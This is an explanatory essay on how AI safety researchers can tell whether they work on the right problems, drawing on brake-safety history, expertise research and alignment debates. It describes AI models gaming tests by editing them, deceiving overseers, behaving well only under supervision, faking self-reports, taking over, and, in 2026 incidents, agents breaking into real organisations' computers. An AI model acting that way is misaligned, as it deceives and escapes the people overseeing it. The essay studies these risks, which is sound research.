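# Working on long-term AI safety without feedback: how researchers can tell whether they are addressing the right problems

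## What does a feedback loop give a researcher, and what is missing here?

Long-term AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from future artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are more capable than any researchers can study now. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An everyday example of misalignment is a coding assistant that is asked to fix a program that fails its tests, and instead edits the tests until the broken program passes. Long-term research addresses the same mismatch in systems so capable that people might not notice it or might be unable to correct it.

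Researchers began working on long-term AI safety before they had much to experiment on. Everitt, Lea and Hutter surveyed the work in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), when artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, was still hypothetical. They defended the effort partly as a precaution, like putting up earthquake-safe buildings in a city where an earthquake is unlikely. They also admitted that researchers "can only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" of such a system. Builders have more to go on, because they can study earthquakes that have hit other cities. A safety researcher can spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter, or on a solution that rests on a false assumption, without anything exposing the mistake.

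In most applied work something does happen, and car brakes are a good case because the surprise came late.

### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

A driver who stamps on the brake in an emergency tends to lock the wheels. The driver cannot steer if the front wheels lock, and the car may spin if the rear ones do. An antilock brake system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. Between 1988 and 1991, the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested ABS at its facility in Ohio, trying each vehicle with the system on and then off.

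*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports excellent test results. In 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel ABS working, no vehicle swung out of line. With the system off, on a slippery wet road sealant, vehicles swung in 72 of 88 stops, eleven times by more than 45 degrees. ABS shortened stopping distances by about 14 percent on wet asphalt and concrete but lengthened them by 28 percent on gravel. The tests also showed that four-wheel ABS was better than the rear-wheel ABS fitted to many pickup trucks. The rear-wheel system kept trucks straighter but let the front wheels lock, so the driver still could not steer around anything.

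By 1994 enough cars with ABS were on the road for NHTSA to look at deaths. It compared the last two model years without the system with the first two that had it. To allow for differences in how many of these cars were on the road and how much people drove them, it measured other fatal crashes against collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which ABS hardly affected. The older cars had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes, in which the car rolled over or hit a fixed object, and 1,021 of the dry-road collisions, a ratio of 0.42. The cars with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54, which is 28 percent higher. By the same measure, fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 percent and those with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains by 27 percent, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. NHTSA called the rise in run-off-road crashes surprising because ABS had done well in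 stopping tests.

Investigators guessed that the pedal's noise and vibration might startle drivers into lifting their foot, or that drivers might pump the pedal as they would with ordinary brakes. NHTSA also looked into whether people drove faster because they had ABS. From the mid-1990s, public campaigns taught drivers to keep their foot on the brake, and in crash data for 1995 to 2007 the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes of cars had shrunk to 9 percent. That rise was still statistically significant, and Kahane and Dang could not explain it. ABS reduced crashes overall, by 6 percent in cars, but its net effect on fatal crashes stayed close to zero.

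Trying their work out gave the brake engineers a better solution, with four wheels instead of two and drivers who knew what the pedal would do. It also gave them evidence about whether they had picked the right problem. NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew to brake firmly and steer gently, and none of the tests began with a car already sliding. Electronic stability control, which builds on ABS, is aimed at sliding itself. It monitors the steering wheel and the car's motion, and brakes single wheels or cuts engine power when the car starts to lose control. Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, estimated that it cut passenger cars' involvement in fatal crashes by 23 percent, and in fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55 percent. Stability control had been on sale since 1987, so nobody invented it in response to the disappointing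 figures for ABS. But those figures, together with the later ones for stability control, are good evidence that locked wheels caused a smaller share of deaths than the track tests had suggested.

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, observing the result and correcting the next attempt. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about but cannot measure. For brakes, stopping distance on a track is a proxy for lives saved on the road. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans, of General Motors, wrote that antilock brakes had convincingly improved braking on the track, but that their effect on crash risk in actual driving was less clear.

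Ground truth is the fact a test is meant to reveal, known independently of the test. Spam filtering has plenty of it, because a person can read a message and tell whether it is spam. The programmer Paul Graham could therefore score his filters exactly in *A Plan for Spam*. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in his collection, with 1.2 percent false positives. After about six months of adding such rules, he concluded that the approach was wrong, because the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch and stricter rules blocked more real mail. He switched to a statistical approach, and by the end of the year Graham (2002) reported that statistical filters routinely caught over 99 percent of spam with almost no false positives.

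Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for the proxy. For example, the word "click" is a good sign of spam until spammers learn that filters look for it and stop using it. Similarly, if developers train an AI model to earn high marks from human graders, it may learn to give answers that graders like, including wrong answers whose errors the graders cannot detect.

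### A disease that has not yet appeared

Adam Shimi, who studied how alignment researchers come by their knowledge, proposed a comparison in 2021. Suppose someone asks you to cure a disease that has not appeared yet. You have no patients to examine and no samples, and you cannot try a drug and see whether anyone recovers. Alignment looked worse still to Shimi, because the technology that would cause the trouble did not exist either. He did not conclude that experiments were pointless. Researchers could study simplified versions of the problem, or existing systems that resembled the future ones. Each result would then need a further argument, that the resemblance holds in the respect that matters, and he thought that scientists and engineers elsewhere can mostly do without such an argument because they can go and check. (He also raised the possibility that there would be only one chance to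 get it right.)

AI safety researchers can run tests, but they have no records of real-world failures for the systems that worry them most. This leaves three separate things uncertain, and discussions of whether a piece of research is "useful" often fail to distinguish them.

One unknown is whether the problem will arise at all. NHTSA knew that wheels lock, but a researcher who works on AI systems that deceive their overseers to gain power doesn't know whether future systems will do that or go wrong in some way that nobody has thought to study.

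Another unknown is whether the proposed solution would work if the problem did arise. A solution can pass its tests and still do little good in practice. For example, antilock brakes (ABS) passed every stability test that NHTSA set but had almost no net effect on deaths.

The last question is whether anyone will use the work in time. Even a proven device can spread slowly. Stability control was in fewer than 20 percent of vehicles sold in the United States through model year 2005, eighteen years after it first went on sale, and regulators required it on all new cars only from September 2011. Unlike car makers, AI safety researchers are working to an unknown deadline. Everitt and colleagues collected estimates of when AGI would arrive, which ranged from a few years to never.

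The work prevents harm only if all three turn out well, so its chance of success is the probability that the problem arises, times the probability that the solution works given that it arises, times the probability that people adopt it in time given both. If each probability were one half, the work would have a one in eight chance of preventing harm. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows how quickly moderate doubts compound. Good news about one factor can also mislead. For example, a laboratory may adopt a technique that does nothing for the problem its inventor had in mind.

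Later events may also fail to show whether researchers worked on the right problems. If no catastrophe comes, the research may have prevented it, or there may never have been one to prevent. NHTSA could tell such cases apart because it could compare similar cars with and without ABS. Very capable AI will arrive only once, so researchers can't compare the outcome with what would have happened without their work.

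Researchers have responded in two broad ways. Empirical research makes claims that researchers can check by experimenting on existing systems. For example, they might train a model with a new method and compare how often it gives false answers before and after. Conceptual research makes claims that neither experiments nor formal proof can readily check. One example is the informal argument that AI systems with very different final goals would all tend to acquire resources, because resources help with almost anything. Experiments provide a feedback loop but don't measure the systems researchers are ultimately concerned about, while conceptual arguments address those systems without a feedback loop. Many projects combine both kinds of research, and the importance of a paper with careful measurements may still depend on a conceptual claim in its opening paragraph.

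### When experience makes judgement better

Whether experienced researchers develop a feel for what matters depends on conditions that psychologists have studied in other professions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they agreed, and they described intuition as recognition. For example, a nurse in a neonatal ward senses that an infant is falling ill because she has seen the signs before, even if she cannot list them.

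Two conditions therefore have to hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Some uncertainty is compatible with these conditions, and poker players can be skilled even though they sometimes lose hands. Stock picking and long-term political forecasting are not regular enough. Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only where the task is itself predictable, so the second condition depends on the first.

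Long-term AI safety gives researchers little opportunity to learn from experience. A nurse's hunch draws on hundreds of cases, but no safety researcher has seen even one in which a safety method was tried on a system far beyond human ability. Nobody knows whether the field is regular enough to learn from. There may be stable relationships between what present models do and what much more capable ones will do, in which case the field resembles medicine before anyone kept records. If there are none, or only weak ones, further decades of practice would not help.

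That verdict applies to only part of these researchers' work, however. Someone who trains and tests models every week gets quick, clear answers about those models, and probably has good intuitions about which experiment will work. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill at some tasks and not others fractionated expertise, and consider it normal among professionals. They give the example of skilled firefighters facing a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its structure's heat shielding. The danger is that people carry confidence earned on the familiar task over to the unfamiliar one. They cannot detect this by introspection, because a baseless intuition feels the same as a sound one.

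Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions were self-fulfilling. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, describes a somewhat similar problem among newcomers to alignment. Alice spends months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, finally understands why that is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and stays. The essay argues that Bob has not addressed any likely bottleneck. That may be right, but the field lacks the ground truth needed to check such a judgement.

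Researchers also can't replace their judgement with a statistical rule, though such rules often do better than experts in noisy fields. Kahneman and Klein say such a rule requires, among other things, a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. Long-term AI safety lacks the first two, and the third is unlikely. Neither these requirements nor Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a hunch apply to explicit argument, in which a researcher sets out reasons for others to criticise, though argument can fail in its own ways.

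### What has changed by late 2026

In 2018, Everitt and colleagues could describe every existing AI as confined to a narrow domain, such as Atari games, board games or driving. General-purpose systems now write software, work on mathematics and carry out long tasks by themselves, and researchers can study them directly. In Shimi's disease analogy, this is like being able to study related diseases that already exist. People have now observed some failures that were once conjectures, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations.

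This reduces the uncertainty about whether problems will arise, at least for those that have already appeared. It also gives researchers a limited way to learn about transfer, the degree to which a result on present systems holds for later, more capable ones. Someone who finds that a method works on this year's model can predict that it will work on the next one, and soon check. A researcher who had done that a dozen times would have the beginnings of a track record, which nobody could have had in 2018.

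The track record does not extend to systems whose work humans cannot check. Suppose an AI system designs its own successor, and the design is too long and intricate for any expert to assess. Its developers want to know whether the system designed it honestly. They can ask the system, ask another one, or test for the faults they have thought of. Graham could open the email and read it, but these developers have no equivalent step. Building the system would not give them one, so they would still be unable to tell whether their safety work had succeeded.

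## Why might trial and error not work for this problem?

Engineers on the Apollo programme tested their equipment in as many conditions as they could and redesigned it until it stopped breaking. Engines blew up, seams gave way, and metal sheets warped in the simulated temperatures of outer space. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi (2022) uses the programme as an example of what people can achieve when they are free to fail and try again, and doubts that alignment researchers have that freedom. He lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers tend to make without noticing, and gives reasons to think that each may be false of very capable AI.

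One or two of these assumptions fail in many other fields, but Shimi thinks alignment is unusual because all six may fail together. He asks researchers to debate the assumptions without insisting that they reject them. An appendix gives the stronger view of Conjecture, the AI company he worked for, that all six will fail by default.

### Six assumptions of ordinary science

A problem is bounded when it has limits an engineer can estimate. A bridge designer works out the heaviest load the bridge will carry, and most cryptography is secure only if attackers have limited computing time. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how good AI systems will become at working things out and changing the world. The laws of physics set one, but it is far too loose to help a designer. Some computer scientists do work on problems without such limits, for example networks where a message may take any length of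 time to arrive. Shimi would accept a safety method that works at any level of capability, or one that works up to a limit that somebody can enforce or show to be real. He objects to people assuming a limit in order to make the problem solvable.

Researchers have direct access when they can examine the thing they study, as chemists can. Geologists, by contrast, often have to reconstruct events that nobody can rerun. Of the difficulties in AI safety, lack of direct access has eased the most since 2022, but researchers still cannot examine the systems that worry them most, which would be far more capable than humans.

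Trial and error requires that people can try again after a failure. When a rocket engine explodes on a test stand, engineers lose time and money, but they can build another. A sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goal might prevent anyone from switching it off and trying again.

Relaxed ergodicity, a term adapted from physics, means that one can predict a system's later behavior by averaging over the things it might do now, as physicists can for gas in a box. The method fails when something is searching for a rare outcome. Suppose cleaners have knocked the dial of a combination safe thousands of times and never opened it. Those knocks are very little help in predicting what will happen when a burglar works through the combinations in order. A capable AI system would resemble the burglar, because it could bring about situations too improbable to appear in any data researchers had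 collected beforehand.

Closedness means that researchers can study a thing apart from its surroundings. In computer security, a correct proof that a cipher is secure may leave out the chip running it, and the amount of electricity the chip draws can reveal the key. AI systems can also use things that the designers of a test left out. The agents that broke into real organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests that were never supposed to reach those computers.

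Shimi calls the last assumption Newtonian, after the physics in which a push moves an object in a predictable direction. Tumours often don't respond so predictably. If a drug blocks some of the signals a cancer depends on, the cancer may keep growing by using others. Similarly, developers who penalise an AI system for deceiving them may get an honest system, or one that deceives them in ways they don't penalise.

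When one of these assumptions fails, it can weaken another. People often propose waiting until very capable systems exist and studying them then, which would make the lack of direct access matter less. Waiting is safe only if the first such system can fail without disaster, so the proposal depends on iteration. Iteration in turn depends on boundedness, because without a limit on what a system can do, its first failure could be arbitrarily bad. Relaxed ergodicity is less likely to hold when closedness or the Newtonian assumption fails, because a system that can exploit its surroundings or work around a correction has more ways to make improbable things happen. Securing one assumption can also support another. If developers could keep a system's abilities within a known limit, they could safely let it fail and learn from the result.

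### Four ways a good test result can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, came to similar worries by asking what a successful safety test would prove. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky (2022) wishes that AI safety were like car safety. Car makers crash test cars, the results are a fairly good guide to real crashes, and a fault the tests miss usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall. The history of antilock brakes suggests that car tests are a little less reliable than he implies, since they gave no warning of the rise in run-off-road crashes. Crash records later revealed the problem, but he doubts that AI developers can count on a similar second chance.

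Suppose developers catch an AI system giving false answers, change its training, and then catch it less often. The system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his competitors were disqualified for doping. Investigators concluded that Armstrong had doped too, but not until more than five years after his last win. In Shimi's terms, the Newtonian assumption has failed, and the developers can't see the failure in their own measurements.

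The King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well only while people are in charge. Lear divided his kingdom between two daughters who flattered him until they had it. Karnofsky also mentions the Volkswagen engines that switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators can test a car on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over to see what it does. Relaxed ergodicity fails here because behaviour under supervision is no longer a guide to behaviour without it, and iteration fails because researchers would see the unsupervised behaviour too late to use what they learned.

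The lab mice problem is a lack of direct access to the AI systems that researchers are worried about. Karnofsky thought the systems of 2022 were too limited to show the behaviour he feared, so studying them was like studying human medicine by experimenting only on mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, and much of it has passed. Researchers now have real misbehaviour to investigate, and they train models to have particular flaws, as he hoped they would. There is still reason for his other worry, that once AI systems have roughly human abilities, companies will quickly make huge numbers of copies and use them to build better ones, leaving little time to study them.

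Finally, Karnofsky compares preparing for AI far beyond human ability to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might be able to manipulate people by saying exactly the right things, or reason with concepts no human could learn. This overlaps with Shimi's worry about boundedness, since a method that worked on human-like systems might fail on these without anyone noticing. Karnofsky is unsympathetic to people who feel sure that this scenario will happen and to those who feel sure that it is ridiculous.

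The overlap between the two lists is weaker support than it may seem, because both writers assume a very capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If that assumption is wrong, both writers are wrong.

### Wentworth's case for studying the failures

If trial and error may not work, it matters a great deal to a researcher choosing what to do. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, draws a conclusion about where effort should go. John Wentworth is an alignment researcher, and his argument can be set out in four steps, of which the third is implicit in the essay:

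1. If people can align AI by trial and error, humanity probably survives, because they will see the problems and fix them.
2. The futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly futures in which trial and error fails.
3. Research reduces the risk most in the futures where things would otherwise go wrong.
4. Researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails.

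He mentions two familiar ways trial and error could fail. AI might suddenly become much more capable, so that the first system after the jump has to be right, or a system might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Most of the essay covers plainer failures that he considers more robust.

One reason trial and error might not work is that people hide problems when they mean to solve them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the program from reporting errors, which is easier. Over time, customers have a worse experience while the dashboard looks better. He sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more of what they approve. RLHF removes the faults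 that people notice and leaves, or even favours, those they systematically overlook. This can happen without the model intending anything, so it applies to weak models as well.

Trial and error can also fail because people don't know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to run in a garage, builds it, and finds that it works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Further tests of how well it generates power wouldn't lead him to ask. An AI system could raise the question, but he might be unable to judge the answer. Wentworth compares him to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which of them is right. Choosing better advisers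 doesn't solve this, because choosing them well takes some of the same knowledge.

Harm can also build up slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have shown what lead did to people over decades. Wentworth suspects that AI could do similarly gradual damage, perhaps by making people less able to notice or resist what is happening to them, though he doesn't present this as likely.

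Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, described the failure that Wentworth considers most fundamental. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which one works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such test, because Bob looks equally convinced whether he has understood the matter or been manipulated. Many goals come in similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and reducing crime, and trial and error favours the one that people can measure. Wentworth also believes that working out what we want from AI is itself a large part of alignment.

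Organisations often hide problems and miss slow harms, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth's explanation is that people with twentieth-century technology would have found it hard to wipe out the species, even by mistake. That seems right, but it means that his argument depends on both broken feedback and the claim that AI systems will be powerful enough to make an undetected problem fatal.

### Does the argument hold?

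The second of the four steps does not follow from the first alone. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that trial and error could align AI, but in 5 percent of those cases AI still kills everyone because a developer in a hurry skips an available fix. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, trial and error cannot align AI, and half of those end in extinction. The risk of extinction is then 4.5 percent from the cases where trial and error could have worked and 5 percent from the others, so nearly half the risk comes from the cases that Wentworth tells researchers to neglect. His second step also assumes that trial and error is likely to fail, and he has put the probability of that close to one.

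Critics who replied under the essay objected instead that its argument depends on a false dichotomy between trial and error working and failing. Feedback can be better or worse, and there is presumably some level of quality above which humanity survives. If that level is not too high, a method like RLHF, which both fixes problems and hides them, might be enough to reach it. The critics said the argument rules out this possibility from the start.

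Wentworth replied that ordinary incentives already lead people to do this sort of trial and error. Customers complain about faults, engineers file bug reports and companies pay testers. Training away a reported fault is one of the easier things a developer can do, so it will happen whether or not alignment researchers work on it. Extra research on RLHF would then make a difference only if the ordinary effort fell just short, and he thinks it very unlikely that humanity will succeed or fail by so little. His critics thought such close cases were common enough to matter, and might deserve most of the attention even if they were rare.

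The history of stability control in cars is some evidence against his view. Car makers and buyers all had reason to want fewer deaths, yet most new cars in the United States still lacked the system in model year 2005, years after it first went on sale. Ordinary incentives can work slowly even when a working fix exists, so "nearly solved in time" is a less unusual outcome than his reply suggests. But he is surely right that companies will give the most attention to faults customers can see, and that researchers who work on those faults are duplicating some of the companies' effort.

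The third step also has a gap. Working on a danger is worthwhile only if the work can change something, and most technical progress has come from trial and error. A researcher who chooses a problem where trial and error is impossible may therefore do less good, even if the danger is larger. When a commenter raised this, Wentworth agreed that one of the main ways to make progress is to make hidden things visible enough to iterate on, and said this is why he values interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The two sides are thus closer than they first appear, since both want feedback on problems that currently produce none. They disagree about whether improving today's methods will provide it.

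### One chance at the decisive moment

The "first critical try" is the first use of a system so capable that people could not undo an alignment failure. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in the field. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that most of the danger comes from having only one such try. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which of their ideas worked.

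Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that this conflates two claims. He accepts that people must get alignment right at the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and see which remedies work on them.

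Yudkowsky had in fact written that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. He returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), where he insists that having one chance never meant learning nothing first. He uses space probes as examples. NASA had flown other probes before it launched Mars Observer in 1992, and it understood the physics and chemistry extremely well, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced the conditions of the full flight.

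His other probe is more worrying for anyone who plans to correct an AI system after releasing it. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that they could fix mistakes after it landed on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a fix.

But people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) cites the Moon landing as proof. They do it by practising where the stakes are lower and the conditions are similar enough. A critical try is also not a reason to worry by itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one with respect to poison, and it is fine because poison is so unlikely. The level of concern should depend on how likely failure is and how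 much people can safely learn about that likelihood.

In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, several readers agreed that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people can learn *enough* beforehand, while his critics kept answering whether they can learn *anything*. Others pointed out that the dispute is then about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems transfers to stronger ones, and that stories about space probes can't be used to measure this. They seem right, because excellent preparation was enough for Apollo but not for Mars Observer, and we can't tell from either case which one AI will resemble.

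Yudkowsky expects few lessons from weak AI systems to transfer to strong ones because the situation changes. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, even if the person stays the same, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Christiano expects more to transfer. Developers train each generation of systems as capabilities gradually rise, so he sees no reason to expect one enormous leap from weak systems to strong ones. Gradual progress answers only part of the worry, because a loan that grows by a dollar a day still eventually reaches an amount the borrower would steal. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, offers a better reason for hope. AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, and those early attempts would give developers useful information.

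The critical try may also be partly avoidable. Carlsmith defines it as the first point at which AI could take over if it chose to, and he thinks people should try to prevent any single system from reaching it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. That may mean relying on other AI systems for defence, and a group of systems could then take over by cooperating. Preventing them from communicating secretly would help, but several systems might also seize power separately at about the same time, for instance during a war. If their attempts were more spread out, people would have more time to notice and correct each one. People may not know when the critical try is happening, or whether a more capable system will soon require another.

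Christiano concedes to the pessimists that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. This concession also makes Wentworth's point about incentives less reassuring, because customers cannot complain about a fault that has not yet appeared.

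### Could very careful iteration still succeed?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an essay from October 2025, tests Wentworth's confidence on an imagined case. A company has built Yunna, an AI system of roughly human level that can run as thousands of cooperating copies. Its developers trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down, but their training examples contained mistakes, so it is only approximately corrigible. Specialists read its reasoning, study its internals and set traps for it. The essay asks whether they could improve Yunna step by step until it was fully corrigible. It agrees with Wentworth that they would probably fail, but disagrees with him about whether anyone can know this in advance.

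The writer roughly estimates the probability that each main danger ends in disaster: 25 percent for a sudden jump in capability, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. If the same precautions protected against all of them, the chance could be as high as 30 percent, and if the dangers overlapped as little as possible, it could be zero. The writer calls the exercise thinking out loud, and it is more useful for comparing the dangers than for the final figure. Confusion about corrigibility contributes most to the risk, and it is the danger that vigilant engineers are least equipped to deal with.

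In the comments under the 2025 essay, Wentworth objected to an earlier step, the writer's hope that a roughly corrigible system will search its own reasoning for signs of trouble and report them. He replied that training can reward reports that sound like the product of such a search but cannot directly reward the search itself, and that faking a search may be easier than doing one. Current models, like people, sometimes settle on an answer and then make up an explanation of how they reached it.

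The writer answered with the example of a student learning algebra. One correct answer proves little, but each harder test the student passes without hints is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks this reasoning fails in practice. He says people who use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are related, so badly that the evidence is as likely to move them in the wrong direction as the right one, and they should therefore ignore it.

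That is too sweeping as a general rule, though it may be true of some tests. Track tests of antilock brakes predicted their effect on wet-road collisions fairly well, but NHTSA needed crash records to find out that the tests did not predict how often cars would run off the road.

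## How can a wrong assumption go unnoticed?

NHTSA's test drivers were experts, so they would have stopped just as well on the track whether or not ordinary drivers knew how to use antilock brakes. If someone wrongly assumed that ordinary drivers would do equally well, the track results could not reveal the mistake.

A wrong assumption survives most simply when the test for it gives the same result whether the assumption is true or false. People easily miss this because they ask whether a result fits what they believe and forget to ask how likely it would be if they were wrong. In Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem, for example, an AI system that gets better at lying looks like an honest one. Developers who no longer catch the system lying may believe it is honest, when they have only ruled out that it lies carelessly.

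A measure of success can also rest on the wrong assumption. A doctor who believes that fevers come from an excess of blood might judge his work by how much blood he draws. With practice and sharper instruments, his numbers would improve every year even if bleeding killed his patients, because he doesn't record who recovers. A researcher can likewise be careful, honest and productive without learning whether the theory behind the work is correct.

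Many studies may also share the assumption. If ten people tell a visitor that it is noon, he will feel sure of it, even if all ten read the same church clock and the clock is wrong. Results that rest on the same assumption are correlated evidence, because they all mislead together if the assumption is wrong. Repeating a study is a good way to catch carelessness and bad luck, because a second team is unlikely to make the same slip. But if every team tests its method on present AI models and assumes that the result will hold for later ones, even a hundred successful repetitions don't show whether it will.

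### What ten successes are worth

Bayes' rule shows how large this effect can be. The rule multiplies the prior probability of every possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new safety technique has a 30 percent chance of working on future systems, and researchers test it in ten experiments on present models. If results on present models transfer to future systems, each experiment has an 80 percent chance of succeeding when the technique works on future systems and a 40 percent chance when it does not. If results do not transfer, each experiment has an 80 percent chance of succeeding either way, because success on present models is then unrelated to success on future ones. Suppose all ten experiments succeed.

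One researcher assumes transfer, so she considers only two possibilities, that the technique works or that it does not. Ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, if it works, and 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, if it does not. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.3 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0322 and 0.7 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00007. The first product is 99.8 percent of the sum, so she is now almost certain that the technique works.

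Her colleague gives transfer a 50 percent chance, and thinks this has no bearing on whether the technique works. He has four possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior | Probability of ten successes | Product | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results transfer, technique works | 0.15 | 0.107 | 0.0161 | 23.1% |
| Results transfer, technique does not work | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.05% |
| No transfer, technique works | 0.15 | 0.107 | 0.0161 | 23.1% |
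| No transfer, technique does not work | 0.35 | 0.107 | 0.0376 | 53.8% |

The two rows in which the technique works add up to 46 percent, and the two in which results transfer add up to 23 percent. The successes have made him doubt transfer more than before. If results did transfer, he would have expected some failures, because he thought the technique probably didn't work.

Further successes would barely raise his confidence that the technique works. They can only count against the second row, in which results transfer and the technique does not work, and ten successes have already reduced that row's probability to almost nothing. He was 45 percent sure after five successes, and no number of further successes would take him past 46.2 percent. Evidence about transfer would help much more. If he had started out 90 percent sure that results transfer, the same ten successes would have left him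 81 percent sure that the technique works.

Confidence can even fall as favourable results accumulate. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory can test for a trace element found in British clay, but the test is wrong 30 percent of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element, and those pots test positive 90 percent of the time, whichever country they are from. After five positive results, the probability that the pot is British reaches about 95 percent. With further positive results it drops back towards 50 percent, because an ordinary British pot should have tested negative a few times by then. Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick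 him out are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The same happens in the safety example if experiments on present models are very easy. If they succeed 95 percent of the time when results do not transfer, the colleague's confidence peaks at 39 percent after three successes and falls to 34 percent after ten.

Real experiments are probably more informative than this, because even a poor guide to future systems may be slightly better than none. Confidence would then eventually rise again, but slowly. If a success had a probability of 80 percent when the technique works and 75 percent when it does not, it would take nearly fifty successes to multiply the odds that the technique works by twenty.

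### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool that a large part of the field was also working on. The team measured its progress in ways that gave little evidence of whether SAEs were useful.

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE is a second neural network, which researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

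activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a dictionary entry, which is a list of numbers, and each f is the strength of that entry. For any one word, nearly all the strengths are zero. The DeepMind team trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries for a single layer of its Gemma 2 model. Training penalises an SAE for the difference between the two sides of the formula and for the number of entries it uses. Researchers don't specify what the entries should mean, but work that out afterwards by looking at passages in which an entry is strong. Some entries stand for something recognisable, such as question marks.

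Researchers hoped the entries would be the concepts the model itself uses. People could then read off what the model was representing at any moment, perhaps including an intention to deceive them.

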